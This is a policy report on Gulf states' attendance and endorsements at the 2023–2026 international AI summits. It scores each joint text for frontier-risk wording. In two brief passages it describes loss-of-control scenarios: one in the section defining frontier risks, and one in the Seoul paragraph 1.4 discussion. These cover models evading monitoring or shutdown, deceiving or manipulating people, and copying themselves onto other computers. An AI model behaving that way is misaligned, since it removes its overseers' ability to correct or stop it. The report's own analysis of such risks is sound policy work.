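# Gulf states at the international AI summits, 2023–2026: who signed, what was said, and how far they backed frontier-risk language

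## The four summits and the Gulf institutions that took part

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments met at four international summits on artificial intelligence (AI), first at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each summit produced at least one joint text that governments could put their names to. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have taken part since the first summit. The other four members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman) appear in the summit records much less often.

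Some of these texts warn of severe harm from the most capable AI systems, such as help with making biological weapons. The lists of names alone don't show whether the Gulf delegations backed that language, resisted it or merely accepted it, because a government will sign if it worries about the danger or if it only wants a seat at the next meeting. Interpreting a Gulf signature also requires knowing what each summit was for, who wrote its text, how little being listed commits a government to, and which Gulf body agreed to the text.

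### From "safety" to "action" to "impact"

| Official name | Dates and place | Host | Joint text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Safety Summit | 1–2 November 2023, Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024, Seoul | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement (ministers) |
| AI Action Summit | 10–11 February 2025, Paris | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
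| AI Impact Summit | 16–20 February 2026, New Delhi | India | New Delhi Declaration |

*AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction for participants and the public, describes a meeting focused on the misuse of frontier AI and the loss of control over it. The British hosts left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other forums and limited attendance to around 100 people.

*UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists Saudi Arabia and the UAE among nine countries at Bletchley that belonged to none of the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, where much of the earlier diplomacy on AI had taken place. The summit therefore gave both Gulf states a place at a small meeting they had no established right to attend, which was a reason to go and sign the declaration whatever their views on catastrophic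 risk.

Countries could also sign the declaration without agreeing with the British emphasis. On the summit's first day, US Vice President Kamala Harris asked in a speech at the American embassy in London whether losing a healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm is not "existential" for the patient. The United States still endorsed the declaration.

The Seoul summit added innovation and inclusivity to safety as aims. All three are in the title of the ministers' text, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published as *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Like Bletchley, the summit had two tiers, with a small group of invited leaders meeting in one session and a wider group of ministers in another. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists eleven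 parties to the leaders' text, none of them from the Gulf. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were in the ministers' tier. Seoul also produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of promises by AI companies, including two from Abu Dhabi.

France changed the summit's focus as well as its name. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, and invited more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. The three objectives in the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* were wide access to reliable AI, a smaller environmental footprint, and effective and inclusive global governance. Safety came under one of five themes, "Trust in AI", and Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action* described safety as no longer the central pillar of the event. Shortly before the opening, the news site Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot,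 who ran the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

India moved further in the same direction. IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme, announced a shift from "high-level political statements to demonstrable impact", and in *About Summit* it organised the event around three "sutras", or guiding principles: people, planet and progress. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, said that delegates had discussed loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

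The 2023 and 2026 texts cover largely different subjects, so if a government signed both, its 2026 signature is very weak evidence about its attitude to the subject of the 2023 text.

### Frontier AI and frontier-risk language

The British hosts defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it three years later. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments added specialised systems that could cause comparable harm, such as a model built only for biology.

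Three harms come up most often. The first is help with weapons. For example, a model could guide a person with basic laboratory training through each step of growing and spreading a dangerous pathogen, and correct their mistakes. The second is cyberattacks. A criminal group might use a model to find an unknown flaw in a hospital's software and write the code that exploits it. The third is loss of control, which can happen without a malicious user. A model working on a long task could acquire aims that its developers did not intend, and get around their attempts to monitor it or shut it down.

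According to CSIS, participants in the 2023 Bletchley discussions considered the AI systems of the time fairly easy to control and no threat to human existence. Delegates who accepted wording on loss of control were therefore acknowledging a concern about later models.

Frontier-risk language is wording that names harms of this kind or sets out what governments or companies should do about them. The governments at Bletchley named such a danger when they wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The ministers in Seoul went on to agree to work together on thresholds for severe risks, including the risk of models helping people build biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A threshold here is a level of risk or dangerous ability that should trigger stronger safeguards.

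General praise for "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" does not count as frontier-risk language, because it could equally describe a bank's customer-service chatbot. The distinction matters for the Gulf record because officials everywhere use such phrases freely, and readers can easily mistake them for a position on severe risk.

### How a summit text is made

The summits have no charter, membership rules or permanent staff. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo with about thirty authors, describes an improvised sequence in which each host shapes the event around its own priorities. Eighteen months later, *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) found the same informal structures and host-driven agendas. The host also usually decides whom to invite.

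As far as the documents show, the host's officials write a text and send it to other governments, which comment in private through ministry staff or "sherpas" and then each decide whether the host may list them. Sherpas are the personal representatives who prepare summits for heads of government.

Two drafts became public. The first is the Paris statement as of 30 January 2025, eleven days before the summit opened, which Transformer printed in full in *Leaked*. It begins with participants from "XX countries", so the wording was well advanced while the number of countries was still blank. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's AI Safety Institute, told the site that signing would not suit the new US administration, and that Britain should then consider declining too. Both countries declined. CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs that signed. According to CSIS, Britain found the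 text too vague on global governance and national security, while the United States reportedly disliked its multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and the environment.

The other draft comes from the New Delhi summit. On 10 February 2026 the secretariat of the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments meet, sent a working party a restricted paper, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The cover note calls the attached text "revised", so at least one earlier version existed. The draft has only the letters A, B and C in place of the endorsing countries' names. The final version, in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), changes the body only by correcting spelling and grammar and deleting a placeholder, so any bargaining over substance had ended at least nine days before the date on the declaration.

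In the final days, India sought more signatories. On 20 February its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that the summit statement would be published a day late. "We are just trying to maximise the number," he said, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). The statement had more than 70 signatories by then, and Vaishnaw hoped to pass 80, but he would not describe its contents. Nolan reported 88 endorsements when the text came out, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later gave 91. A host that wants many signatories has good reason to leave out anything a government might refuse, which probably helps explain why the text is so bland.

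Neither draft records which government asked for what, and the final Bletchley and Seoul texts don't show how they were negotiated either. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* distinguishes levels of involvement, from attending and observing to negotiating directly, and a listed participant could have been involved at any of them. A Gulf delegation could have argued for or against a sentence about biological weapons, and the published text would not show it.

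If the host writes the first draft, as is customary, Emirati officials will do so for the 2028 summit. In New Delhi the UAE announced that it would host that summit and co-chair the 2027 summit in Geneva with Switzerland, according to Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026), which carries the text of the UAE's state news agency. The Swiss have since set the Geneva dates, 21 and 22 June 2027, and the theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' notice, *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), does not mention a co-chair, so it is unclear how much of the drafting the UAE will share in Geneva.

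### What endorsement does not do

Endorsing a summit text creates no legal duty. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, governments "resolve", "affirm" and "encourage". The declaration sets up no inspections or penalties, and it allows for approaches that "may differ based on national circumstances". Countries can also join after the summit, as New Zealand did almost a year later, on 23 October 2024. The New Delhi text describes nearly every initiative as "voluntary".

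The United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration even though the head of its delegation, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios, had said at the summit that the Trump administration "totally" rejects global governance of AI. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes the endorsement alongside that speech and points to the declaration's "voluntary" and "non-binding" wording. A Saudi or Emirati signature on the same declaration is therefore not much of a commitment.

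The summits may still matter. Velasco and colleagues argue in their 2025 memo that regular meetings kept governments and companies answerable for earlier promises, citing the companies that promised in Seoul to present risk-management plans by the Paris summit. Organisers of earlier summits contributed to the memo through a workshop, so it is not a fully independent assessment. But its argument is plausible, because outsiders can check whether a public promise has been kept. For the Gulf, that makes conduct after the summits better evidence than the signatures.

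### The Gulf institutions

The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) represented Saudi Arabia at Bletchley and Seoul. This government body, established by royal order in 2019, is responsible for the kingdom's policy on data and AI.

The central figure for the UAE is Omar Al Olama, who became Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence in 2017 and whose title now also covers the digital economy and remote work. He and his office belong to the federal government, which acts for all seven emirates.

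The two Emirati signatories of the Seoul company commitments are both from Abu Dhabi. G42 is a technology company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Its shareholders include Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is not quite a company but a research institute under the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body. Although neither signatory is clearly separate from government, they made their commitments for themselves and not for the UAE, and declarations endorsed by the federal government do not bind them.

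No Saudi organisation has a comparable place in the series. Velasco and colleagues outlined a core group of 16 members to negotiate on the most advanced AI, which included the UAE but not Saudi Arabia or any other Gulf state.

TII also had a commercial and political interest in how the summits treated risk. It launched its Falcon language model in 2023 and released it openly for others to download and adapt. Computer Weekly's *Falcon and beyond* presents that openness as part of Abu Dhabi's wider plan to depend less on foreign suppliers. CSIS noted general scepticism towards open models at Bletchley, because nobody can withdraw one after discovering a dangerous ability in it. The criticism seemed to be aimed almost entirely at Meta's Llama 2, but the argument applies equally to Falcon. By New Delhi, the hosts were recommending open-source applications as a way to spread AI's benefits, which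 was much closer to Abu Dhabi's existing position.

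## How to establish which Gulf states attended and which signed

Governments endorsed six texts at the four summits. Paris and New Delhi produced one each, while Bletchley and Seoul produced two each because the leaders' session agreed a separate text from the wider group's. The UAE endorsed four of the six, Saudi Arabia three and Oman one. Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain endorsed none.

| | Saudi Arabia | UAE | Oman | Qatar | Kuwait | Bahrain |
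| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Attendance:* government on the Bletchley attendee list | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Bletchley safety-testing statement, 2 November 2023 | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| Seoul Declaration and its annex, 21 May 2024 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
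| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Paris statement, 11 February 2025 | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The Gulf Cooperation Council did not sign any of these texts, though the European Union did, as did the African Union Commission in Paris. A Saudi or Emirati endorsement therefore doesn't cover the other member states, and the statement "the Gulf states signed the Bletchley Declaration" is wrong because four of the six did not.

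The host government's own list is the best evidence for each row, but it is worth comparing with a second version, because the first Paris list contained a mistake and the New Delhi list grew after India announced the declaration. It is also worth searching the whole list, because a state may not appear under the expected letter. Saudi Arabia is under K, as "Kingdom of Saudi Arabia", in the Bletchley Declaration and under S in the New Delhi one. The French version of the Paris statement lists the UAE as "Emirats arabes unis" but places it near the end, between the Netherlands and Ukraine, because the translators kept the English order.

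### Bletchley: two different groups of 28

The UK government updated its list of confirmed attendees the day before the summit opened. The list names 27 governments besides the UK, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, for a total of 28 countries. The declaration also lists 28 countries, plus the EU. From the totals alone, a reader would conclude that every government that attended also signed.

The attendees and endorsers differ slightly. New Zealand is on the attendee list but was not among the original 28 endorsers. Chile endorsed but is not on the attendee list, which dates from 31 October, so it may have confirmed late. New Zealand signed later, bringing the current total to 29 countries and the EU, but a 2023 article that gives 28 is still correct for its date.

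The two Gulf governments at the Bletchley Park summit, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, both endorsed its declaration, although the declaration alone doesn't quite prove it. It lists them under the words "The countries represented were", which could mean only that they attended. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), the press release from the first day, names both among the countries endorsing the text. The hosts' closing account, the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), also says the attending countries agreed to the declaration on 1 November.

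The attendee list contains one other Gulf name, the Abu Dhabi research institute TII, under "Academia and civil society". This gave the UAE a second group at Bletchley, but it has no bearing on the government's endorsement. The list does not include G42 or any Saudi company or university.

On the second day, a smaller group of world leaders and their deputies, executives from the leading AI developers, and some civil society representatives met. This session produced the safety-testing statement, a plan for governments to take part in testing new models before release. According to the UK government's summary, "a number of countries" agreed to it together with the companies, but the summary does not name those countries. *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, puts the number at ten, including Britain, the United States and major EU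 members.

The table's entries for the Bletchley safety-testing statement rest on a comparison with Seoul. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government and annexed to the leaders' Seoul Declaration, acknowledges the Bletchley statement and takes up the same kind of work. It comes from the EU and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The same ten countries, none of them a Gulf state, very probably backed the Bletchley statement, since the number matches Bird & Bird's and both texts came from leaders' sessions.

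Saudi Arabia and the UAE agreed to the Bletchley declaration on the first day of the summit. The next day, about ten governments agreed to test frontier models before release. Summaries of the summit can easily merge the two agreements, but the two Gulf states' names on the declaration are not evidence that they joined the testing plan.

### "Seoul" can mean several texts

The leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration and its annex on the first day, and the ministers adopted their own statement on the second. An Emirati name in the Seoul records could be that of the UAE, which endorsed the ministers' statement, or of G42 or TII, which signed the company commitments.

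In the copy from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the ministers' text opens with "We, the Ministers of", followed by 27 countries, including both Gulf states, and a representative of the EU. The same sentence ties their agreement to the discussion at the ministers' session on 22 May, so it is reasonable evidence that both states took part as well as endorsed the text. The wording is firmer than Bletchley's "countries represented" because the ministers themselves are the subject of the sentence.

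The total is one lower than at Bletchley. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but are missing from the ministers' statement, while Mexico and New Zealand are on the statement but were not among the original Bletchley endorsers. In all, 25 countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, endorsed both texts at the time of the summits.

Confusing the Seoul texts can lead a researcher to overstate or understate the Gulf's part in the summit. The leaders' list for the Seoul Declaration includes no Gulf state, so it is false to say that the UAE signed it. But a researcher who checks only that list will wrongly conclude that the Gulf took no part in Seoul. The second mistake is probably more damaging here, because it misses the ministers' text, in which Saudi Arabia and the UAE accepted much more detailed wording on severe risks than at Bletchley.

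### Is Saudi Arabia really missing from the Paris list?

Saudi Arabia endorsed the main ministerial text at Bletchley and Seoul and the general declaration in New Delhi. Paris is the exception, so its empty cell deserves a closer check than the others. At least three versions of the Paris signatory list exist, and Saudi Arabia is on none of them.

The earliest version of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) appears to be the English release from the French president's office. It has 73 numbered signatories. The first 58 entries are countries, but Estonia appears twice, so the list names 57 countries. The other fifteen are organisations, including the United Nations, the OECD, the AI company Hugging Face and the Paris university Sciences Po. One entry reads "European Commission (and the 27 member states)",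 but all 27 are already listed individually, so adding them again would inflate the total by 27.

In the French text, the AI Action Summit's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), the president's office had removed the duplicate entry for Estonia, added Cambodia, and dropped all the organisations except the EU and the African Union Commission. That left 60 entries, 58 of them countries. The Canadian prime minister's website carries an English copy of the AI Action Summit (2025) statement with the same 60. Both lists have no entry for Saudi Arabia where it would belong, between Rwanda at number 42 and Senegal at number 43. The UAE is number 55.

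The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* gives a figure of 58 countries, which matches the second list but is off by one for the first.

Cambodia's addition shows that the list stayed open for a while. On 11 February the French president's office said that more countries might sign in the hours after the event, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025), and other counts suggest that a few did. By the next morning the UAE's state news agency was reporting 61 countries, according to Aletihad's *61 countries agree on 'open, inclusive, ethical' AI at summit in France* (2025). A day later Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) gave 63 signatories, made up of 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission.

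Taken at face value, that breakdown means three countries joined after the French text came out. It rules out the easiest explanation, that 61 is 58 plus some organisations.

Saudi Arabia seems unlikely to be one of the three late signatories. Climate Action doesn't name them, so the three published lists can't rule it out completely, but the Saudi government would have had little reason to keep quiet about joining France, India and China on a text that the United States and Britain had declined. The "No" in the table is secure for the lists of 58 countries and very probably correct for any longer list.

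Saudi Arabia's absence from the list of signatories shows only that it did not endorse the Paris statement. The statement refers to participants from more than 100 countries, far more than any count of signatories. US Vice President J.D. Vance spoke at the summit, but his government did not sign. The state news agency's report, as printed by Aletihad, said the summit brought together representatives from 61 countries, which was the number of signatories. That could wrongly suggest that countries missing from the list did not attend. The list does not explain why Saudi Arabia did not sign.

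### Counting the New Delhi signatories

The totals for New Delhi range from 86 to 92, mostly because some include organisations and the counts were made at different times.

India announced the declaration on Saturday 21 February 2026. That day The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it. The total of 88 matches the number of endorsements in Nolan's report.

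The list on the website of the Embassy of India in Belgrade is slightly longer and may be slightly later. Its 89 entries are 87 countries, one more than in the newspaper's count, followed by the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a United Nations agency. Vikaspedia's total of 91 is between the totals of this list and the longest one.

The longest list, on the Indian foreign ministry's page for the AI Impact Summit (2026), has 92 entries, best reported as "90 countries and two organisations" (the EU and IFAD). A name-by-name comparison shows that the list grew by the addition of Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala, which are missing from the embassy's version. The two versions otherwise match, and both include three Gulf states: Oman, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The choice of version therefore affects only the total.

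News reports are less reliable for names than for totals, because journalists name only a few countries as examples. The National mentioned "the US, China and the UAE" among the 86 countries and left out Saudi Arabia and Oman. A similar sentence about the Paris summit would have named every Gulf signatory, because the UAE was the only one. Readers need the full list to tell whether a report has left out any Gulf states.

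The same newspaper reported that Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, the Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi, led the UAE's delegation, which is direct evidence that the UAE attended. The list of endorsers is weaker evidence of attendance, because governments were still signing after the summit and some may not have attended. Still, the declaration opens with "We, the participants", who "gathered in New Delhi on 19 February 2026", and most of the governments on the list presumably sent someone.

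### Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman

Oman's endorsement of the New Delhi Declaration is the only one by any of the four smaller Gulf states. Eighty-nine other countries also endorsed it, including Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, so the endorsement is very weak evidence of Oman's views on frontier AI.

None of the four is on the Bletchley attendee list. The UK government published the names of those who had confirmed but not of those it had invited, so the list doesn't show whether the four declined or were not invited. More likely, they were not invited. Bletchley had about 150 representatives, and companies, universities and campaign groups took many of the places, which left room for only a few governments from each region. The two from the Gulf were those with the largest AI ambitions.

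The opening sentence of the Seoul ministers' statement links the countries it names to the discussion in the room. Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman are not among them, so they probably did not take part in that session, but New Zealand's example at Bletchley shows that such an omission is not proof.

The list of Paris signatories is almost useless for establishing who attended. Participants came from over 100 countries and at most 61 countries signed, so all four states could have attended without signing. But some participants came from companies, universities and civil society, so not every country represented necessarily sent a government delegation. Qatari researchers, for example, could have gone to Paris without any Qatari official.

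The gap between attendance and endorsement was smaller in New Delhi, where over 100 countries sent delegations and 90 endorsed the declaration, but Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain could still have attended without endorsing it. Oman probably took part, given the declaration's opening words.

Apart from this indirect evidence about Oman, the attendance of the four states at Seoul, Paris and New Delhi remains unconfirmed. Their state news agencies and foreign ministries are the obvious places to look, because Gulf governments routinely announce ministers' trips abroad. Until such an announcement turns up, a writer can safely say that Qatar did not endorse the Paris statement, but not that it stayed away from the summit.

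## How to measure what each text says about frontier risk

The Seoul Ministerial Statement includes detailed wording on chemical and biological weapons, while the New Delhi Declaration contains nothing like it. A list of endorsers counts a signature on either text equally, so determining what a Gulf government accepted by signing requires comparing the texts themselves, preferably with a test that someone else can repeat and dispute.

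### Six questions and a word search

The test covers the four texts that at least one Gulf state endorsed. In each text, the reader looks for:

1. frontier AI, by name;
2. misuse of AI for weapons or cyberattacks;
3. loss of human control over AI;
4. a call for capability thresholds;
5. a call for outside evaluation, by someone other than the model's developer;
6. a task for governments on these risks, with a date.

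Half of the items on the list are about the danger and half are about the response. Explicit wording scores one point. Wording that comes close but leaves the reader to infer something important scores half a point. General phrases such as "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" score nothing.

| | Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Paris statement (2025) | New Delhi Declaration (2026) |
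| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier AI by name | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Weapons or cyber misuse | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Loss of human control | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Capability thresholds | No | Yes | No | No |
| Outside evaluation | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Dated task for governments | No | Yes | No | No |
| **Score out of 6** | **3½** | **6** | **0** | **0** |
| Gulf endorsements | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

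A word search is a useful check on these scores because it involves very little judgement. The counts below leave out titles, headings and lists of endorsers.

| Word | Bletchley | Seoul (ministers) | Paris | New Delhi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "frontier" | 8 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| "risk", "risks" or "risk-based" | 18 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| "safety" | 12 | 20 | 4 | 0 |

The search can't replace reading the texts, because it also counts uses of a word that have nothing to do with dangerous models. One of the 20 hits for "safety" in the Seoul text is in the phrase "social safety nets".

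### Bletchley: the danger without the thresholds

The fourth paragraph of the declaration, as the UK government published it, is the decisive passage. There, the signatories wrote that particular risks arise at the "frontier" of AI from "intentional misuse" and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. The signatories were "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". The line about potentially catastrophic harm comes next and describes that harm as "either deliberate or unintentional".

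The declaration earns the point for misuse even though it never uses the word "weapon", because "such risks" refers back to intentional misuse and the question asks about misuse in cybersecurity. A stricter reader could give half a point. "Issues of control" is a mild phrase for a machine that its operators can't stop, but the signatories used it twice, and the mention of alignment makes the meaning clear enough.

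Outside evaluation is the hardest criterion to score. The signatories gave developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through safety testing and evaluations, but did not specify who should do the testing. They also said their own policies would include tools for safety testing and "relevant public sector capability". This may mean that governments would examine models themselves, so the text scores half a point. The explicit plan for government testing is in a separate statement issued the next day, which no Gulf state appears to have joined.

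The declaration sets no threshold at which anyone has to act. Its signatories only encouraged developers to be open about their plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities". The only date is in the closing hope of "meeting again in 2024", which isn't a task on severe risk, though a generous reader might give it half a point.

### Seoul: the ministers' text in detail

The copy of the ministers' statement from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has numbered paragraphs, and four of them contain nearly all of the statement's language on frontier risk.

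In paragraph 1.2 the ministers recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models, and their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations". The second role covers only models that come from a government's own jurisdiction and could pose severe risks. Recognising a role in promoting evaluations is also weaker than promising to carry them out, so half a point would be defensible. But the ministers used the word "external", which the Bletchley text lacks. The clause had some practical relevance for the UAE, where TII was already developing its Falcon models, although it would have applied only if a Falcon model became capable enough to pose severe risks.

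In paragraph 1.3, the ministers recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means to deliver them. The word "meaningfully" matters because a model that repeats a textbook account of how anthrax spreads adds little to what a library offers, while one that works out why a particular culture keeps failing might help a would-be attacker past the obstacle that had stopped them. The ministers linked this risk to existing law, including the conventions on chemical and biological weapons and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep such weapons away from non-state actors. They left out cyberattacks, which the Bletchley signatories had included.

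In paragraph 1.4 the ministers addressed loss of control in much plainer terms than "issues of control". They described models that "evade human oversight" by getting around safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by "autonomous replication and adaptation" without human approval. A model might, for example, copy itself onto other computers and keep itself running there. The paragraph covers a model's "capability or propensity" to do these things, whereas the one on weapons mentions only capability. The distinction is sensible, because a person supplies the intention when a model helps to build a weapon, while a model needs both the capability and the propensity to escape oversight.

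Paragraph W3, near the end, sets out the ministers' plan to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without adequate safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could create such a risk. One such capability might be guiding a novice through growing a pathogen, and the matching threshold would be the point at which the guidance became good enough to work. The ministers had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The UK government presented this as the first time that countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds.

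The promise was still fairly loose. "Plan" and "ambition" are cautious words, and Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* noted that the statement "lacked specificity". The ministers did not choose a government to lead the work or decide what should happen once a model crossed a threshold. A scorer who wants a firm commitment could therefore give half a point for the dated task. A full point seems fairer, since the ministers said what they wanted to produce and by when, and outsiders could check in February 2025 whether it existed.

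Texts score higher for naming specific dangers and responses. The Seoul ministers' text is more specific than Bletchley's about both, so it scores higher, even though its language is calmer and it doesn't use the word "catastrophic".

### Paris: one risk, to information

The AI Action Summit statement deals with safety mainly in its three-sentence fifth paragraph. The signatories linked the benefits of AI to "advancing Trust and Safety". They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their part in international cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They also promised to continue work on transparency and to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", which is the statement's only use of "risk". Information integrity is about whether people can rely on what they read and see, so the obvious risks to it are fake videos and automated propaganda.

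The Bletchley list also included disinformation, as one of the risks that frontier systems might amplify. It is the only item on that list that remains in the Paris statement.

Three passages should not earn half a point, though a reader might be inclined to give it. The first praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits, which produced texts about frontier AI, but a government can praise a past meeting without repeating what its participants agreed. The second includes "audit" in a list of projects that a new platform for public-interest AI would support, but doesn't suggest that anyone would audit frontier models. In the third, the signatories look forward to several events in 2025 and reaffirm a commitment to a scientific panel and a global dialogue at the United Nations. The events have dates but no assigned work on severe risk, and the panel and dialogue have no date.

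Another copy of the AI Action Summit statement has a note, missing from the Canadian copy, saying that it "relates to civil applications and use of AI only". The note excludes military AI, but the Seoul paragraph on weapons was about non-state actors misusing frontier models, including ones on public sale, so the note doesn't explain why the AI Action Summit statement leaves weapons out.

The Seoul ministers had made Paris the deadline for their proposals on thresholds, but the Paris statement does not mention thresholds. Transformer pointed out the gap when it published the draft. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told the site that the draft was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". That is a campaigner's judgement, but anyone can check what the draft's safety paragraph contained by reading the final statement, where it appears unchanged.

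### New Delhi: "potential security aspects"

A search of the AI Impact Summit declaration for "frontier", "risk", "safety", "safe", "harm" and "control" returns no matches. The closest it comes to frontier-risk language is under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", where the signatories agreed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

The Bletchley signatories used almost the same construction, affirming that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks and of actions to address them is especially urgent". The New Delhi sentence has "security aspects" instead of "risks", leaves out the actions, and has "remains important" instead of "is especially urgent". It is impossible to tell whether the Indian drafters worked from the older sentence, but comparing the two is a quick alternative to scoring the full texts.

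"Security aspects" could mean stopping a criminal from using a model to break into a hospital's computers, or protecting the model itself from hackers. The rest of the sentence mentions "security in AI systems", which suggests protecting the model. Because a signatory could have either meaning in mind, or neither, the phrase scores zero, though half a point for misuse could be defended.

News coverage can make the sentence seem more definite than it is. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, the declaration took a cautious tone on risks ranging from misinformation to "devastating new pathogens". The pathogens are the reporter's example and are not mentioned in the declaration.

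The same sentence of the New Delhi declaration recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Governments at Bletchley had said that developers had a strong responsibility for safety, and the Seoul ministers reaffirmed it. The New Delhi declaration also recognises a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools and benchmarks that anyone can adapt. An outside evaluator could use such tools, which might justify half a point, but the declaration does not call for anyone to evaluate a frontier model.

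The signatories also did not give themselves a dated task. They could easily have set one, since the UN's new scientific panel and its global dialogue on AI governance, due to meet in Geneva, were both under way. The Paris signatories had at least mentioned both, but this declaration did not, and DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) called their absence "particularly striking".

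### When the language disappeared

If a reader resolves every doubt above as harshly or as generously as possible, Bletchley scores between 2½ and 4½, Seoul between 5 and 6, Paris no higher than 1½ and New Delhi no higher than 1. The scores are rough, but there is little doubt that Seoul ranks first and Bletchley second, or that the drop came between Seoul and Paris, which were less than nine months apart.

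Other counts show a different pattern of decline. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted 15 references to "AI safety" at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. Their Bletchley and Paris figures can be reproduced by counting "safe" as well as "safety". But their Seoul figure comes from the leaders' declaration, which no Gulf state endorsed. The same search of the ministers' statement gives 25. For the two Gulf signatories, then, safety language increased in Seoul before falling sharply, though part of the increase is due to the statement's greater length. A table based on the leaders' declaration doesn't show this increase.

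Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a reference page with its own keyword analysis, lists 44 uses of "frontier" for Bletchley, 15 for Seoul and none for any later summit. The Bletchley Declaration contains the word only eight times, so the 44 is probably a total from several documents. The broad trend is the same, but anyone quoting a count should name the exact text behind it.

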